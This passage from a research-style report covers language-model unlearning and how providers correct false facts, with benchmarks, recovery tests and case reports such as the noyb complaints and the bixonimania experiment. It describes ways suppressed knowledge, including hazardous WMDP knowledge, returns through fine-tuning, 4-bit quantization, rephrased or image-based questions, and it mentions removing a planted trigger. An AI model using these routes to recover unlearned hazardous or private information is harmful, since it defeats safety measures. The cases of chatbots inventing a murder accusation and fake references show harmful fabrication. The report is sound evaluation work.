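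Training data mattered as much as the choice of method. Llama-3.2-3B trained with NPO on only direct questions and related facts to retain still revealed 96% of the Challenger facts in answer to at least one question. With SUITE's broader training set, it revealed 12%. With RMU, the model revealed 100% after training on either set. The RMU model trained on the narrower data also reacted to the capitalized word "Challenger" wherever it appeared, but not to lowercase "challenger".

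Peleg and colleagues' own method, JensUn++, trains the model toward a specific refusal. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and can't exceed a fixed maximum:

- The forget loss is the JS between the model's next-token probabilities and the refusal.
- The retain loss is the JS between the model's next-token probabilities and those of the original model.

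The first token counts for half of each loss, because a wrong start diverts the rest of the answer. JensUn++ also rescales the forget loss during training so that neither loss dominates. In some examples, the answer begins with part of the old response, and the model has to break off and refuse. The refusal, such as "I am unable to verify this information," comes from the model's own replies to questions about things that don't exist.

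They then had models forget the four topics one after another. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over the topics:

| Method | Facts still revealed | Gibberish answers about the topics | Other questions answered correctly | Closest other facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95 | 0.4 | 53.2 | 44.0 |
| Gradient difference | 38 | 84.1 | 47.4 | 17.3 |
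| NPO | 29 | 25.3 | 43.3 | 24.0 |
| PDU, a constrained-optimization method | 33 | 79.6 | 51.8 | 30.7 |
| JensUn, the earlier version | 14 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 25.3 |
| JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 51.6 | 38.7 |

JensUn++ clearly gave the best balance, and results were similar on two other models, with 3 and 9 billion weights. The comparison somewhat favors JensUn++, since Peleg and colleagues designed both the method and the benchmark, and they tuned every method on one of the four topics. Unlearning also still damaged the facts closest to its targets.

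The other methods can introduce new false statements. When asked about a widely reported incident in Britney Spears's life, a model that had unlearned it with NPO made up a different scandal. JensUn++ avoids this by specifying what the model should say, which makes it closer to training in abstention than to matching a retrained model. This doesn't show whether the old facts remain in the weights.

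### Learned falsehoods as forget sets

Maini and colleagues acknowledge that real unlearning first requires someone to find the forget set, a step TOFU skips by supplying one. Some learned falsehoods have identifiable sources, such as the papers behind "vegetative electron microscopy" or those that cite an invented reference. Even then, the forget set should contain only the falsehood, not the whole document, because a paper with one fabricated reference among 50 may be accurate in every other respect.

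A popular myth is harder to unlearn when developers can't find all the training data that repeats it. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) studied how to undo the effects of manipulated or incorrect training data when developers have found only part of it. Popular unlearning methods, and even retraining on the remaining data, failed to restore accuracy on the affected examples unless developers had identified nearly all the bad data. One method did remove the effect of a planted trigger using only a partial sample of the bad data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) concludes that a retrained model is no longer the gold standard in this setting, because unidentified bad data stays in the retain set.

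Suppose that thousands of pages repeat the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, and a developer finds nine out of ten of those pages for the forget set. The hundreds that the developer misses remain in the retain set, so the retain loss would train the model to keep the myth while the forget loss trains the model to drop it.

Removing a false claim also doesn't supply the true one. Di Gennaro and colleagues note that the usual forget losses specify what should become less likely but not what the model should do instead. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to the wrong author of a paper, 1% to the right one, and 9% to other wrong names. If unlearning cuts the wrong author's probability to 9% and the others rise in proportion, the right author gets 9.1% and the other wrong names get 81.9%. The model will still be wrong about 91% of the time. A retrained model might do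 better if the retain set clearly states the right author, but an approximate method gets that benefit only if its training includes the correct statement, which makes it much the same as factual editing.

### Invented references have no forget set

The formal goal of unlearning fails for a reference that the model made up. If the RFM article that GPT-4.1 invented appears nowhere in the training data, then D_f is empty and D_r is the same as D. The standard for comparison is then a model trained on exactly the same data, so leaving the original model unchanged would count as exact unlearning, even though it would go on inventing references. Xu and colleagues make the general point that an unlearning request for a language model need not correspond to any identifiable part of the training data, and that such a request needs its own target and its own standard of success.

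A developer could still write the invented reference into an artificial forget set and apply NPO. But NPO lowers the probability of the whole sequence, and a change at one point is enough to do that. If the model became ten times less likely to end the reference with page 10, the weight at β = 1 would fall to 0.18, and the model could still produce the same nonexistent article with different page numbers. Suppressing the title more strongly would risk damaging the model's recall of the real paper by Fader and colleagues, whose title begins with the same four words.

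Training a model to refuse works better in principle, because it doesn't depend on where the false statement came from. SUITE, however, targets everything within a topic, such as one disaster. Real and invented references share the same topic, so a model that refused every request for papers on RFM would withhold the real ones too. BOUND instead separated real package names from invented ones. It measured success by how often the model invented new names, which a comparison with a retrained model would not have shown.

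## Recovery tests: is unlearned information still in the weights?

JensUn++ reduced the share of facts that a small Llama model revealed from 95% to 3%, but the model may still store the facts it stopped revealing. To test this, researchers change an unlearned model in a way that could not teach it those facts, then ask about them again. Any facts it states again must still have been in the weights.

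### What counts as recovery

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 and that a model had learned this instead. If unlearning truly removes the year, the weights should end up the same in both cases, apart from chance differences between training runs. In symbols,

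I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the right answer, U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can rerun history for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate the remaining information. They split the unlearned facts into two groups, T and V, such as the years of unrelated historical events. Knowing the facts in T doesn't help anyone guess those in V. They briefly train the unlearned model on T, which encourages it to answer such questions again, and test it on V. They then compute

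recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V / accuracy of the original model on V

with both models trained on T first. A rate near 100% means that unlearning hid the facts. Complete removal would not give zero, because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time.

The fairest comparison is with a model that never saw the material. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports this comparison for image-recognition models. After further training, unlearned models regained accuracy on the forgotten examples, while a model retrained without those examples stayed at 50%. Relearning speed can also indicate whether information remains. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a capable model to behave like one that had never had the capability. The trained model still regained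 the capability faster than a model that had never had it.

Slow recovery is harder to interpret. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on artificial grammars and then on text that left out some of the rules. The networks relearned the simplest rules more slowly than an untrained network learned them, because training first had to undo the suppression. Successful recovery can also mislead. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests add substantial new information to the model, so the model may have learned a "recovered" answer from the test itself. Separating T from V guards against this only if the two groups are independent.

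None of these tests suits a composed reference such as the RFM article, because a model that never saw the article could still produce something like it.

### Brief further training

Deeb and Roger used gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to unlearn facts from Llama 3 8B. They then retrained the model on 628 of the unlearned facts and tested it on 157 others. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy. RMU didn't prevent this recovery even when it was strong enough to badly damage the model's other knowledge.

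The results were different for randomly generated birthdays that the researchers had taught by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% after unlearning with gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same retraining, so the first two methods may have removed most of the information. An earlier version of the dataset had seemed to show recovery, but Roger explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* that it gave some names two different birthdays. TOFU's facts also come from fine-tuning, so the benchmark may overstate how well unlearning lasts, though the evidence for this comes from only one dataset.

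*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) found that training on harmless public text could bring back unlearned information. In one case, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. This suggested that text on the same topic was responsible for the recovery.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, separated topic from sentence form. They had Llama 2 7B unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors and then asked for the authors' full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for the full names of different authors. To compare sentences, they used

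similarity = 1 − (character changes needed to turn one into the other / length of the longer one)

Training on questions with the same form as the target questions restored more names than training on questions about the same authors, with all three unlearning methods tested. The same-form questions were also more similar to the target questions, with an average similarity of 0.45 compared with 0.23. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored nothing, even though they contained the names. The same-form questions restored names after a few updates.

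The repeated wording explains this recovery. Every target answer begins with something like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning suppressed those words more than the names. Retraining on the same form restored the wording, which brought back the names. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the questions before unlearning, 50 steps were enough to prevent any recovery. The model's average score on the authors it was supposed to remember also rose from 0.16 to 0.31.

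References follow even stricter templates than these answers, so if a developer unlearned a false reference in one citation style, later training on correct references in that style might bring it back. This extrapolates from authors' names to whole references. Paraphrasing is also harder when a reference has to keep its format.

Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject can raise an unlearned model's scores on the material it was meant to forget. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post, describes fine-tuning unlearned models on school mathematics. Accuracy on WMDP's hazardous-knowledge questions rose for five of six unlearning methods, though in one case the model had improved in general. When someone read the recovered answers, only 40% to 47% looked genuine. The others contained contradictory reasoning or gibberish, so multiple-choice scores exaggerate recovery.

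*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers a possible mechanism for recovery. In very small networks, unrelated training moved the weights back along almost the same line that erasure had moved them. But *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) found that a suppressed secret stayed suppressed through training on background text that didn't contain it, although one training step on the secret itself restored it.

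### Rephrased questions and images

Asking in a different way requires no change to the weights. Peleg and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B unlearn facts about the Challenger disaster, using only direct questions and related facts to retain. The table gives the percentage of facts that the model still revealed:

| Method | Direct questions | Direct, reverse or indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 100 |
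| Gradient difference | 0 | 16 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 |
| PDU | 12 | 92 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 |

A developer who tested only direct questions would have considered RMU a success. SUITE's broader training data largely solved this problem for most methods. With that data, questions in French or Spanish and role-playing prompts raised the share of revealed facts by at most two percentage points.

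Many chatbots also accept images, which offer another way to ask. In August 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, tested facts about 250 people, places and other subjects that models could recognize from a name or a picture. Each fact had a text question that named the subject and an equivalent one that showed it. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B before and after NPO:

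| How the model unlearned | Text questions | Questions with an image |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| From text | 49.8% | 71.0% |
| From text with images | 62.9% | 45.2% |

After unlearning from text, the model said it didn't know exactly where Taylor Swift was born, but it answered "West Reading" when shown a photograph. With all four methods tested, unlearning from images carried over to text better than unlearning from text carried over to images. Neither approach came close to complete forgetting, even on the type of question used in training.

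### Reduced numerical precision

Developers often store weights with fewer digits so that a model needs less memory, a step known as quantization. It adds no facts, so it makes a clean recovery test. With N bits per weight, a common method rounds each weight w to

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight) / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and unlearning changes another weight from 0.23 to 0.24. With 4 bits, the rounding step Δ is 0.1 and both values round to 0.2, which erases the change. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625 and the two values stay distinct.

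Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, measured the effect on MUSE. Methods that protected the model's other knowledge left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The next table shows how closely the models could continue passages from the forgotten Harry Potter books, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
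|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with a retain penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding did not improve the retrained model's recall, which rules out the explanation that rounding itself improves recall. The model unlearned with gradient difference ended up fairly close to the retrained model, so the failure is less severe for some methods than for others.

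Unlearning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, to protect other knowledge. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, found an average change of about 0.00003 per weight in one unlearned model, while the gap between adjacent 4-bit values was about 0.27, so more than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning. They propose pushing the model's outputs on forgotten examples further from its original outputs. They tested this partly on a Twitter misinformation dataset and report that the forgetting survived 4-bit rounding.

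Larger changes can damage the model. Zhang and colleagues applied them only to the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten text. With NPO and retain training, this reduced the 4-bit score from 66.0 to zero, but it also reduced the score for retained knowledge from 53.2 to 43.2. With gradient difference, the model's scores on two tests of truthfulness and factual knowledge fell to almost zero. MASC, the faster method from 2026, did better. Di Gennaro and colleagues report that at 4 bits, its score for knowledge of the forgotten news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8, still below the retrained model's full-precision score of 32.6, while its score for the books fell.

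### Reconstruction from related facts

A model may also work out a forgotten fact from others it still knows. If it no longer states that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both, it can infer that they are. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) introduces DUMIC, which is designed to remove supporting facts as well.

DUMIC first searches for chains of facts that connect the two people, using the model's answers and names decoded from its internal states. Another language model checks whether each chain really implies the target. DUMIC then chooses the set of facts with the lowest total confidence that breaks every chain. Suppose the model has these confidences:

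| Supporting fact | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.90 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.80 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.70 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.95 |

One chain runs through Arthur and the other through Molly. Removing the second and third facts breaks both chains at a cost of 1.5, compared with 3.35 for removing all four facts.

To score the result, Wang and colleagues treat a chain as only as strong as its weakest fact. If that fact's confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the chain scores 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. It scores 1 if the model gets any fact in it wrong. They unlearned 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels in each of two models. These are the results for NPO with retain training:

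| Facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B: chains weakened | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma 4 31B: chains weakened | Gemma 4 31B: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Targets and DUMIC's selection | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

DUMIC avoided most of the damage caused by removing everything, but on Gemma it left many chains fairly strong. It also became less effective with more targets. On Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. The score measures whether the model still knows the supporting facts, which only indirectly indicates whether it would infer the target.

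How useful DUMIC is against a learned falsehood depends on whether the claims that support the falsehood are true. A model that has learned the ten-percent myth may also have learned that most brain cells are idle, and removing that claim would help. If the supporting claims are true, DUMIC would remove accurate knowledge to stop one false inference.

### Models that never saw the material

Developers can avoid the need for unlearning by filtering information out of the training data before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models on data filtered to exclude hazardous knowledge, then tried to teach it to them. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Their ignorance was not permanent, and *Deep Ignorance* notes that a few thousand more steps would cost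 very little, although good training data on the subject might be hard to obtain.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with suppression by interleaving steps of gradient ascent on medical text while pretraining models on a filtered corpus. A model with a billion weights then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had only been through filtering and so had never seen the material. This resistance is useful against misuse, but it is further evidence that relearning speed depends on more than what the weights still hold. Stronger suppression also made the models worse at predicting the text they were meant to learn, though this tradeoff improved with model size.

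Filtering an existing model's training data means pretraining a replacement. Roger adds that a filter must remove enough that a large model can't guess the missing information, without weakening the model's knowledge of neighboring subjects. Developers also have to get the filter right on the first attempt, because experiments on small models are an imperfect guide to large ones.

Filtering out false claims raises a further problem, because a filter that removed every page mentioning the ten-percent myth would also remove the pages that refute it. Fabricated citations that have been published are easier to target, since a program could check references against a catalog before training. This would keep a model from learning those citations, but not from inventing new ones.

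### Whether suppression is enough

If the unlearned information is a private address or instructions for making a weapon, someone may be trying to recover it, and one success may be enough to cause harm. Roger argues for removing such information rather than suppressing it because people keep finding new prompts that get around suppression, so a developer can never test them all. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that removal is a stronger requirement than safety needs, and that their test can't guarantee it, since a method that hid each fact in a different part of the model could pass.

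The argument is weaker for an ordinary false claim. Someone who retrains a model to state that people use only a tenth of their brains gains nothing, because they had to know the claim already. The claim does harm when someone asks a normal question and believes the answer. Reliably suppressing the claim prevents that, and may damage less of the model's other knowledge than trying to remove it.

Ordinary maintenance sometimes undoes suppression. Rounding weights to 4 bits, a routine step, reversed much of the forgetting in several methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated mathematics sometimes did too, and the earlier tests of factual editing found that fine-tuning can erase edits. By contrast, the secret in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* survived incidental training. After Peleg and colleagues used JensUn++ on four topics in turn, the model still revealed none of the facts from the first three. However,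 most of these experiments used true or arbitrary facts. A suppressed falsehood might be less likely to return if the developer has also taught the model the right answer, because the two would compete.

Developers can't predict which unlearned claims will return. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measured how accessible unlearned facts remained in models' internal states. Models in which these facts were more accessible recovered them in fewer training steps (a correlation of −0.70), but the measure did not identify which individual facts would return. Developers therefore need to test each corrected claim with its own questions, in several wordings, after every update and at the numerical precision users will get.

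A company that runs its own chatbot can do this. It can also add a filter outside the model, which fine-tuning and rounding don't affect. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that such methods preserve general ability. A developer who publishes the weights has less control, because other people will round and retrain their copies and may omit the filter. Suppression is also riskier when the false claim is an accusation against a named person. Strangers may ask about that person in many ways, and the model can do harm by repeating the claim even once, even if nobody was trying to recover it.

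## Case reports: false facts in deployed systems and how providers responded

Outsiders can usually test a commercial chatbot only by asking it questions. If an answer changes, they can't tell from the new answer whether the provider retrained the model, added a filter or connected it to a search engine. Case reports show how companies respond to requests for correction, but not how common false statements are, because people mostly report the striking ones.

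### A wrong birthday

On 29 April 2024, the privacy organization noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority about ChatGPT's answers about one man's date of birth. noyb did not name him, but its co-founder Max Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date instead of replying that it didn't have the information.

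The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay (Article 5). People can ask for a copy of their data and for information about where it came from (Article 15), demand a correction (Article 16), and, in certain circumstances, demand erasure (Article 17).

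Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and the company refused. It argued that it could not correct the data, and that it could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, only by blocking all information about him. When he asked for a copy of his data, OpenAI gave him only account information, according to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen.

The simplest name filter is ordinary software that withholds a reply if the name appears in the prompt or the reply. Such a filter would block an accurate description of Schrems's work as well as a wrong birthday, along with replies about anyone else who has the same name. A narrower filter could look for a date of birth next to the name. In its account, noyb doesn't explain why OpenAI ruled that out.

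The GDPR's duties are easy to apply to a customer database, where a company can find a person's record, correct the birth date and say who supplied it. A language model may have no such record. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave a different wrong birthday each time Kalai and colleagues asked, so there was no single date to correct. noyb reports that ChatGPT repeatedly got Schrems's birthday wrong, but not whether it gave the same date each time.

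A birthday is otherwise well suited to factual editing, because it has a named subject and one right answer. Researchers had been editing single facts in open models since at least 2021, so OpenAI overstates the problem if it means that nobody can change such an answer. Its position is more convincing if it means that edits are unreliable, since they often fail in ordinary use and OpenAI would have to repeat and retest them in every new model for everyone who complained.

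### A false murder story

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons. noyb (2025) quotes the answer in a complaint that it filed with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. The answer mixed invented events with details that were true or nearly true:

| Part of the answer | What ChatGPT stated | What noyb and Holmen report |
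|---|---|---|
| Home | Trondheim | Correct |
| Children | Three sons, two of them murdered | He has three sons, and the murders never happened |
| Ages | The two murdered boys were 7 and 10 | The age gap is close to the real one |
| Crime | Convicted of two murders and an attempted murder | Nobody has ever accused him of a crime |
| Sentence | 21 years in prison | None |

The correct details make the story more damaging, because they identify Holmen and make the rest easier to believe. They are weaker as evidence of what the model had learned about him, because Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and a model guessing at a Norwegian family could get the city and the number of sons right by chance. noyb quotes only one answer. Asking the same question many times in new conversations would have given some indication of whether the true details recurred and the crime did not.

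noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and "fine-tune" the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. The first request is straightforward if it refers to the saved conversation, which is an ordinary record that OpenAI can erase. Erasing it doesn't change the model.

The second request is harder to define because the murder story, unlike Schrems's wrong birthday, has no single correct replacement. For a private person, the best reply is usually that the model doesn't know who he is. Fine-tuning could teach a model to give that reply about Holmen, but the model could still invent a crime for the next unknown person. Unlearning would not help if the model made the story up, since there would be no training data about it to use as a forget set. Blocking Holmen's name would deprive users of much less information than blocking the name of a public figure.

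Holmen had complained to OpenAI directly and received what noyb calls a template answer. By the time noyb filed its complaint, OpenAI had released a model with web search, which noyb acknowledged might make the false story less likely to appear. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports OpenAI's response that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since updated its models.

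Neither statement shows what the newer model would answer about Holmen with search turned off. His case is also unusual because it was publicized, so a search for his name can now find news reports that the accusation was false. Another private person with the same problem would not have such reports to correct the model's answer.

### What regulators had decided by late 2026

Neither complaint had led to a decision by late 2026. Both moved to Ireland because the GDPR normally gives the lead role to the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment, and OpenAI has a subsidiary in Dublin.

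The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows how slowly Schrems's case moved. In May 2024, the Austrian authority tried to settle the dispute and warned that it would otherwise send the case to Ireland. In June, OpenAI sent Schrems a further reply about his data, which noyb considered incomplete. The Austrian authority concluded in September that it did not have sole jurisdiction, and in January 2025 the Irish authority passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit. noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the case as pending 2 years and 5 months after filing.

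In Holmen's case, noyb opposed the transfer, arguing that Norway's authority should decide because the Dublin office mainly did sales work and had no real say over the model. The Irish authority was nevertheless in charge by 30 June 2025, and noyb listed the case as pending 1 year and 8 months after filing.

Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in 2024, but mainly for problems other than false facts. The violations involved the legal basis for training, transparency, a data breach and age checks. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that a court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, without immediately publishing its reasons. It was the only final GDPR enforcement decision in Europe about the period when ChatGPT launched. Other complaints about invented personal details, including one in Poland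 by the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, had not led to a final decision.

Regulators have gotten companies to make changes without issuing final decisions. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, age verification and a way for people to keep their data out of training. Meta added output filters, among other safeguards, before it began training on European users' public posts in 2025. These measures can limit what a company collects or what a chatbot reveals, but they don't correct false statements that a model generates.

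The Irish Data Protection Commission's report on its work with AI companies, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has headings on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimization, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy. This is only weak evidence of the Commission's priorities, because the report covers voluntary supervision rather than complaints.

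The law is also unsettled. In October 2026, Meyerdierks and Jansen argued in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether an invented statement about an identifiable person counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT presented the murder story as fact, so Holmen's complaint seems strong on this point. If regulators agree, they will still have to decide whether a filter is enough or a company must change the model itself.

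### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

A scanning error created this meaningless term, and a translation error later helped it spread. According to Gizmodo, Retraction Watch reported in February 2025 that the term may have come from a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls. Snoswell and colleagues, who traced the term through several generations of models, found that it had appeared in 22 papers by April 2025.

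Their tests, in which models continued text from the original papers, provide better evidence of learning than the other cases do. The 17 most likely continuations from a version of GPT-3.5 all contained the nonsense term and were 2.2 times more likely than the next alternative. That version only completed text and had no search tool, so the term must have come from its weights.

However, a model that completes a passage from a badly scanned paper may only be reproducing the scan. The test doesn't show that the model would recommend vegetative electron microscopy to someone who asked how to photograph a cell.

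The error likely came from Common Crawl. The Mozilla Foundation reports that this collection is larger than 9.5 petabytes and supplied over 80% of GPT-3's tokens. Most researchers don't have the computing resources to search that much data for errors, and many developers don't disclose exactly which parts of it they used.

A developer who knows about the term can filter it out before training the next model. But as with the ten-percent myth, a keyword filter would also remove text that explains the mistake, including the article by Snoswell and colleagues. A better filter would remove only text that treats the term as real, so a person or another model would have to judge how each document uses it.

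After the exposure, some publishers retracted the papers and others defended them. Elsevier first tried to justify the term and later issued a correction. Software that screens papers for signs of misconduct now flags the term, which helps editors but doesn't change any model.

Snoswell and colleagues describe no correction by OpenAI or Anthropic. The newest models they discuss, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, still produced the term, and both companies have since released several newer models. The only remedy was to wait for a new model, and these tests can't show whether that worked.

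### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition to show students how text from the web gets into language models. In early 2024, Thunström's team published two blog posts and two preprints about "bixonimania", supposedly a discoloration of the eyelids caused by blue light from screens.

The preprints contained obvious warnings. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Thunström says that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", that the university and its city did not exist, and that the acknowledgments thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The methods section stated that the whole paper was made up.

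By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania, an invented condition, as intriguing and relatively rare, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's account of reporting in Nature. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers responded to questions that named the condition, which can lead a model to treat it as real. Others responded to questions that described only discolored eyelids and blue light, and a model is very unlikely to have produced the same invented name by chance.

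When Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after Thunström ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl and training, but the timing and the amount of text suggest that the chatbots found the material by searching. At most a few months passed between the first posts and the answers, and developers usually finish collecting training text well before they release a model. Thunström's team also published only four documents, while Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands to plant a false fact. A search engine needs only one matching page, and few other pages would contain an invented word.

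Neither Smithsonian magazine nor Scientific American mentions a test with search turned off, so some of the models may also have learned the term. Thunström acknowledges that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time.

The answers changed after Thunström wrote publicly about the experiment, according to NDTV, an Indian news broadcaster. Search could explain the change, because a chatbot that looks up the condition now finds the correction, even if its weights are unchanged. The preprint server has removed both papers, the condition has a Wikipedia page, and journal articles such as *Vaccines, Bias, and the Perils of Non-peer-reviewed Studies* describe it as fictitious. The providers may also have added filters or retrained their models, but the cause can't be determined from NDTV's report.

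Publishing a correction doesn't always fix chatbots' answers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, asked several chatbots about false claims, published articles debunking them and then asked again. Grok and one Gemini model later answered correctly that certain AI-generated images of Earth were not real, but other errors remained. In another test, a Gemini model, helped by search, correctly replied that there were no reports of Prince William challenging London's mayor over the city's priorities. It then falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles from its search as evidence.

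### Retracted papers

Bixonimania also reached a peer-reviewed journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports on 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. One sentence in its discussion of screen time presents bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition and cites one of the invented preprints.

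The journal Cureus published the paper in November 2024 and retracted it on 30 March 2026. For those 16 months, anyone who looked up the term could find it in an apparently sound paper. Thunström believes the paper made chatbots more confident that the condition was real, but it can't explain their answers from April 2024, before it was published.

A retraction doesn't reach a model automatically. The weights of a model trained before March 2026 can't contain this one, and developers may still train later models on the paper. The notice is a separate document with its own DOI, so a collection of articles can include the paper and omit the notice. *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026) mentions a "fictitious disease" but doesn't name it, so a search for "bixonimania" could return the paper without the notice unless the search tool checks each paper's retraction status separately.

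A chatbot would still mislead its user if it left out bixonimania, the invented disease, but cited the paper's other results as sound evidence. The notice also states that the journal no longer trusts the accuracy or origin of the work, although the three researchers disagree with the retraction. Their other results include a link between screen time and darker circles, in which screen time averaged 3.1 hours for mild cases and 6.6 for severe ones.

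Factual editing is a poor fit for this problem because nobody has shown what the right figures are. The link between screen time and dark circles might be real. The retraction changes how much a reader should rely on the study, so an accurate answer has to mention the retraction or leave the study out. A program that checks every cited DOI against a list of retractions could make either correction without changing the model's weights, but it would not catch a model that repeated the finding from memory without naming the paper.

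This case shows how a retracted claim can remain available to chatbots. But the recorded answers all concern one invented condition, bixonimania, so they don't show how often chatbots rely on retracted papers. They also don't show whether any chatbot has cited this one since its retraction.

### What a before-and-after test would need

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes parametric memory from two other kinds that people often confuse with it: contextual memory, which is the text of the current conversation, and external memory, which consists of documents the system can look up. A false answer can come from any of the three. For example, if someone reopened Holmen's saved conversation and asked another question, ChatGPT might repeat the accusation because it was already in the text, even if the newer model would never have produced it.

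To show that a provider had corrected a false fact in a model's weights, someone would have to ask the model about it before and after the change, many times and in several wordings, in new conversations with search and filters turned off. Outsiders can do part of this with models available through an API without search, but companies withdraw old versions, and users can't always tell whether a filter is active.

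Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Schrems's birthday, the answer about Holmen or either of the invented terms. The providers are in the best position to make one, since they have the old weights and control the filters. They could also run the recovery tests that researchers use on open models.
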